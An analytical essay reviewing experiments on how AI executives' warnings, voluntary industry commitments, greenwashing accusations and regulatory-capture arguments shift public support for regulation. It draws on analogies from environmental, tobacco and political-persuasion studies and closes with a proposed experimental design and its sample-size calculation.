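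*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could change the opinions and actions of 14,779 people on various political and charitable matters. The chatbots raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the study found no sign that persuasion which changed attitudes more also changed behaviour more. Talking with a chatbot differs from reading the news, so the size of the effect does not carry over to news coverage. But most experiments on AI risk measure only attitudes, and their results may not predict what people do. For the same reason, the petition signatures that Social Change Lab counted are more useful than people's guesses about what would make them sign.

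It is unknown whether any of these effects last. They might fade within days, but Hou and colleagues also raise the possibility that small effects could accumulate as people repeatedly encounter the same language. The 2023 Dutch panel study found no sign of this, though it was a weak test. The researchers who wrote the mock articles wanted future experiments to show people both sides at once.

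## Experiments on who delivers the message

Most of the experiments on wording did not account for whether a warning about AI comes from a chief executive, a scientist or a senator. In the tests of texts on AI's energy use, which did vary the source, attributing a text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. But neither stands to make billions from AI, so the result is a poor guide to how people respond to warnings from Altman or Amodei.

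To measure a speaker's effect, researchers give all participants the same message, change only the name attached to it, and then repeat the comparison with another message. An executive might be more convincing than a scientist when warning about AI but less convincing when praising it. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the speaker's effect depends on the message. Anyone who expects executives' warnings to be especially credible, because self-interest cannot explain them, is predicting an interaction.

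Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, first analysed American media coverage of AI and the cues elites gave the public about it. Then, in a preregistered experiment within a representative American survey, they randomly varied both the content and the source of media messages, so the experiment could detect an effect of the source. The messages dealt with three subjects that had been prominent in the news: racial bias in decision-making, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models. The outcomes included attitudes and "quasi-behavioral" measures, which are survey tasks that stand in for real political action.

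The abstract describes this design but gives no results. The topics also differ from those of the executives' best-known warnings, which are about loss of control. People might believe an AI developer's warnings about loss of control but not the same person's warnings about racial bias.

### A politician without a party

Until recently, AI and automation took up little space in party leaders' Facebook posts and the main parties' election programmes in the United States, Germany and Italy, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). To find out whether politicians were missing an opportunity, the researchers ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the three countries in October and early November 2024.

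In the control group, only 24 percent knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, and 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The other groups each read a statement by a fictitious politician. In the hopeful version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, he or she predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which were also hopeful, pessimistic or balanced.

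In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8, not significant |

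The pessimistic statement made people want more from government but did not make them noticeably more willing to sign anything. The hopeful and balanced statements made them less willing. This drop was clearest in the United States, at 5.1 points for both statements. In Germany and Italy it was between 1 and 3 points and not significant.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from campaigning on AI, because talk about it demobilises voters and moves them towards the middle. The statements mostly affected people whose existing beliefs they contradicted. The hopeful one, for example, reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The evidence that voters move towards the middle is weaker. Among people willing to sign a petition, the share who chose the balanced one rose by 3.9 points after the hopeful statement and 6.1 after the balanced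 statement. But the share of all respondents who chose it barely changed, so its share of signers rose mainly because fewer people signed the other petitions.

The paper's subtitle refers to "politicizing" AI, but the experiment did so only in a weak sense. People usually divide over an issue when they learn which side their own party has taken, and the politician in the experiment had no party. When asked whether the survey had a political slant, 83.8 percent of respondents said no, and the rest split evenly between left and right. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when Trump tells Republicans that he will not support guardrails, or when Bernie Sanders tells Democrats to ban the most powerful systems, as both have since roughly done.

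About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and detected no effect of the statements on their policy views. Evidence on how long such effects last is rare, but this result can't rule out a small lasting effect. If the four groups were still about equal in size, the margin of error for the difference between two of them was around 5 points, so a 6.7-point effect could have halved without being detected. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also came between the two surveys.

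### Quotations without names

In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group that had publicly warned against federal preemption of state AI laws, published *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six states. They showed five real quotations, from Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV, in random order and without the speakers' names.

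| Original speaker | Main point of the quotation | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo | People who build AI must exercise moral judgement | 60 | Not stated |
| Hawley | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44 | Not stated |
| Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38 | 18 |
| Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35 | 21 |
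| Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear | 32 | 31 |

The pope's and Hawley's statements also had the highest net agreement, meaning the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed. Respondents did not see the speakers' names, so these figures measure agreement with the words alone. The 60 percent agreement with the pope's statement is not evidence that Americans trust him on AI. Similarly, a Democrat who agreed with Hawley's attack on a rich elite might have answered differently after learning that a Republican senator had made it.

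The quotations also differ in length, subject and boldness, so the results are not a clean comparison of arguments. Few people would object to the idea that engineers should have a conscience, but Andreessen's claim that AI is possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created is bolder. Forty-four percent of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with Altman's statement, and the same share took no side on Sacks's. The speaker's name would probably matter most to people like these, who have no firm opinion.

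Toscano and Stone also chose a purely optimistic quotation from Altman, about scientific progress, rather than one of his warnings or his request for a licensing agency. Their test therefore doesn't measure how people respond to an executive who asks for rules.

A second experiment in the same survey did vary the speaker's party. Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a candidate for Congress in the respondent's own district, randomly assigning the candidate a party and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Liability was popular whatever the candidate's party, especially with that party's own voters. Trump voters nationally were roughly neutral toward candidates who supported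 limits on state laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana turned strongly against such candidates.

A party label therefore did not reverse people's reactions to liability for harm to children. One would expect this of an issue on which the parties had not yet taken opposite sides. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Harm to children is also the easiest case for regulation, so the result may not extend to rules on training frontier models.

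### When a whole industry promises to regulate itself

Neither the fictitious politician's statements nor the anonymous quotations include a request for regulation from an AI company. Studies of other industries come closer in one respect, because researchers told participants what companies had done or said about a problem that government might regulate. These studies are analogies to the AI case, and most concern the environment.

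Companies may exceed legal requirements to prevent stricter ones. Malhotra (2019) gives the example of JUUL, a maker of nicotine vaping devices, which stopped selling sweet and fruity flavours in shops, perhaps to prevent a ban on all flavours. Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether such moves reduce support for strict rules among environmental activists, political officials and ordinary citizens. They first asked how strongly people supported rules such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again.

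The programmes required packaging with either 70 percent recycled content (deep) or 30 percent (shallow), and included either every company in the industry (broad) or half of them (narrow). The researchers then used the answers to simulate the contest over regulation. Supporters of regulation won 68 percent of simulations when there was no voluntary programme, 16 percent when all companies made shallow promises, and 4 percent when all made deep ones. People cared most about how many companies joined. Malhotra concludes that greenwashing, meaning environmental claims that exaggerate what a company does, may be effective if the whole industry takes part.

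Small changes in opinion could produce those dramatic percentages. As an illustration (not the researchers' model), suppose that 1,000 randomly drawn voters decide by majority whether to adopt a law. If 51 percent of the population favours the law, it passes about 73 percent of the time, but if support slips to 48 percent, it passes only about 10 percent of the time. A shift of a few points can therefore decide a close vote, but it would make no difference to a rule that 86 percent of people want.

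A later attempt to reproduce the effect mostly failed. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the American population. (ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance goals that companies set themselves.) For the second experiment they picked neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and Malhotra, Monin and Tomz had found their largest effect on that issue.

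Participants read about Walmart's real efforts to limit these insecticides, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, which the researchers consider too small to matter in practice. When they repeated the earlier test of industry-wide promises, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, and the drop was only marginally significant. Keeping only those participants also weakens the random assignment, since attentive readers may differ from the rest.

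Kim and colleagues attribute the small effects to two reactions that partly cancel out. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief that was associated with more support for regulation. They also thought the problem was already on its way to being solved, which was associated with less support.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, had tested the same two possibilities in two studies of politically contested practices, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens. They found that when a company announces such a change, support for a law requiring it can rise, depending on a person's politics. Kim and colleagues appear to be describing this finding when they report a moderate increase, mainly among conservatives. Conservatives may see a rule as less of an imposition when a business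 already follows it. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements to win public support.

The studies above measure opinions, while *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) measured something closer to action. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, the experiment offered people a chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured their political donations and voting intentions. The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation and may have raised it slightly, and a British replication gave similar results. The analogy is more distant here, because participants were making a green choice of their own rather than judging a company's.

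### When critics call the promises hollow

News reports on voluntary commitments usually include a critic who says the companies are insincere. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested such accusations on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about an industry's voluntary efforts, either shops cutting plastic waste or car importers reducing emissions. A third read the same description, followed by a mock magazine article that accused the industry of misleading the public.

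Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's rating of how well the companies' voluntary measures worked by 0.68 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 11 percent of the range. It also made people more likely to think that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest.

The accusation hardly changed demand for laws. Compared with the neutral text, it had no significant effect on support for compulsory reporting or for laws to reduce the use of disposable products and of petrol and diesel cars. Compared with the description of voluntary measures alone, it raised support for compulsory reporting by 0.16 points, which was significant only by a lenient standard.

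Support for restrictions on disposable products was already high, so it had little room to rise. In the plastic case, readers of the accusation also placed more responsibility on consumers, which may have replaced demand for laws. The people who became more favourable to regulation were mostly those who had initially supported it less, such as right-wing respondents and those with weak environmental attitudes.

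### When a company backs a law, or admits harm

The first of the two experiments by Kim and colleagues resembles the AI companies' situation most closely, because some participants learned where Coca-Cola stood on a bill that would have required a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. Participants either read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste or did not. Within each of these groups, the researchers told some people that the company supported the bill, some that it opposed the bill, and some nothing about its position. They could do this without deceiving anyone because Coca-Cola had supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others, much as AI companies have with state laws.

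The pledges improved people's view of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but they did not make the company better at persuading people for or against the bill. If AI companies are similar, Anthropic's reputation for caution may earn it goodwill without giving its views on legislation any extra weight with the public. The comparison measures only how much the pledges added to the company's influence, not how much influence a company's position has without them.

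The tobacco industry, which has admitted the harm its product does, would be a better guide to the executives' warnings. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ordered American tobacco companies to correct decades of deception on subjects such as the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. After years of appeals, the companies began running the corrections on television and in newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

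These advertisements go against the companies' interests, but they are a poor model for a voluntary warning because a court forced the companies to publish them. Readers can easily explain them without assuming the companies are honest. No court ordered Altman to ask senators for a licensing agency.

The tobacco evidence on sources is about warning labels. *Are Some of the Cigar Warnings Mandated in the U.S. More Believable* tested three compulsory cigar warnings, each with four versions of the source. Some warnings were more believable than others, but the source made no difference. The experiment does not test whether people believe speakers who testify against their own interest, because a legally required warning is not an admission by the cigar company.

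### When large companies can afford the rules

The charge of regulatory capture rests on the claim that big firms can absorb the cost of rules while small ones cannot. *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action* (Menon, Nissen and Osgood, 2025) tested how that claim affects support for climate regulation, using a sample of 2,000 Americans in February 2023. One group of 800 read that new limits on emissions would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies, some of which might shut down, and would have fewer negative effects on large ones. Another 800 read the same text with heavily polluting companies in place of the smaller ones and cleaner companies in place of the large ones. The remaining 400 read nothing.

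People who read about company size were about half a point less supportive of regulation on a scale from 1 to 7 (around 8 percent of the scale) than those who read about pollution. They were significantly less supportive than people who had read nothing, whereas the text about pollution made little difference. The mock article on AI's risks raised support for federal regulation by 3.5 percent of its scale. If people react to AI as they did to climate policy, an argument that rules favour big companies could lower support by more than an alarming article raises it.

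Menon and colleagues suspected that the reason was a sense of injustice, since Americans tend to like small businesses and dislike large corporations. The text about size did make people more likely to think that climate rules harm businesses that have done nothing wrong. It lowered support by 0.57 points among people with a colder view of big corporations and by 0.31 among the rest. This difference was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as income and party.

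This is awkward for an AI company that asks for regulation, because the people most suspicious of the company are also the most likely to turn against a rule they think it can easily bear. But in the climate experiment, no company had asked for anything. A request from a large company might increase the suspicion, since it suggests that the company expects to cope with the rule.

### Predictions for AI companies

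The table applies these findings to AI companies' calls for binding rules and their offers of voluntary commitments. Its predictions about public support for regulation are inferences from other industries.

| Finding in another industry | If an AI company asks for binding rules | If AI companies offer voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Promises by a whole industry lowered demand for law in one study and hardly did so in a later one | No direct prediction | Support falls slightly at most, and only if nearly every company joins |
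| One company's programme raised support for law a little | Support rises slightly, because the company no longer seems an opponent | Little change |
| Accusations of greenwashing discredited promises but barely raised demand for law | Calling the request insincere damages the company more than the rule | Critics discredit the promise without winning many people over to law |
| Support fell when people read that large firms would cope easily | Support falls if critics convince people that the rule favours big companies | No direct prediction |

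A company that requests regulation can expect two opposite reactions. Some people will conclude that a rule must be workable if the industry accepts it, and others that it must suit the industry. Estimates from other industries are about 3 percent of the scale for the first effect and about 8 percent for the second. These estimates come from different subjects, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but support for AI rules is already so high that it has more room to fall than to rise.

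The second reaction should also depend on how a company writes its request. An explicit exemption for small developers, like the one in California's SB 53, contradicts the claim that the law would crush start-ups. The exemption can help only if readers hear about it, and a headline about executives begging for regulation has no room for it.

Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the accord of 2026 came close to including every developer. Malhotra's findings imply that partial voluntary commitments like these should weaken demand for law much less than an agreement by the whole industry would, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even an industry-wide agreement would have little effect on the public.

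Promises may satisfy officials more easily than they satisfy voters. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz included activists and political officials in their research. The later experiments, which did not reproduce the effect, studied ordinary citizens, so they leave open whether promises reduce officials' support for legislation.

Surveys give conflicting evidence on whether distrust of the messenger affects support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which uses American data from 2023, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation once it accounted for other attitudes. Support was higher among people who saw AI as very risky and among those who knew more about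 it. If the second study's findings hold more generally, a distrusted company could call for rules without reducing support for them, because people would be judging the danger and not the company.

The analogies may fail for two reasons. Shoppers know Coca-Cola and Walmart from experience, while many people may have used ChatGPT without forming an opinion of OpenAI, so a request for regulation could shape their view of the company as well as of the rule. Some AI developers have also warned that their technology might end humanity, a far graver risk than any Coca-Cola has attributed to plastic bottles. Such a warning may make every other consideration seem minor, or people may find it too strange to believe.

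Promises about AI are also harder to check than promises about packaging. Kolcava points out that citizens mostly cannot verify a company's environmental claims, so they may instead judge whether a promise fits the company's pursuit of profit. Someone can at least measure how much plastic a company uses. A commitment to test a model for dangerous abilities concerns harm that may never occur, and outsiders cannot see most of the testing. People who judge an AI company's promise by whether it fits the pursuit of profit could reach either conclusion, since a disaster would ruin the company responsible but caution could let competitors get ahead.

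The environmental experiments also presented industries whose members largely agreed, whereas AI companies dispute one another's warnings and often disagree about the same bills. None of these studies showed participants companies that disagreed with one another.

A direct test would present one request for regulation and attribute it to an AI company for some people and to an independent scientist for others. It would do the same with a message that praises AI, to see whether the speaker's name helps one message and hurts the other. Such a test needs many participants. Suppose that answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.7, and that the effect of the speaker differs between the two messages by 0.2 points, about as much as the mock article on risks moved support for federal regulation. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold,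 each of the four groups would need

$$n = \frac{4 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1.7^2}{0.2^2} \approx 2{,}270$$

people, or about 9,000 in all. Battiston and colleagues recruited more than that, but they gave their politician no name.
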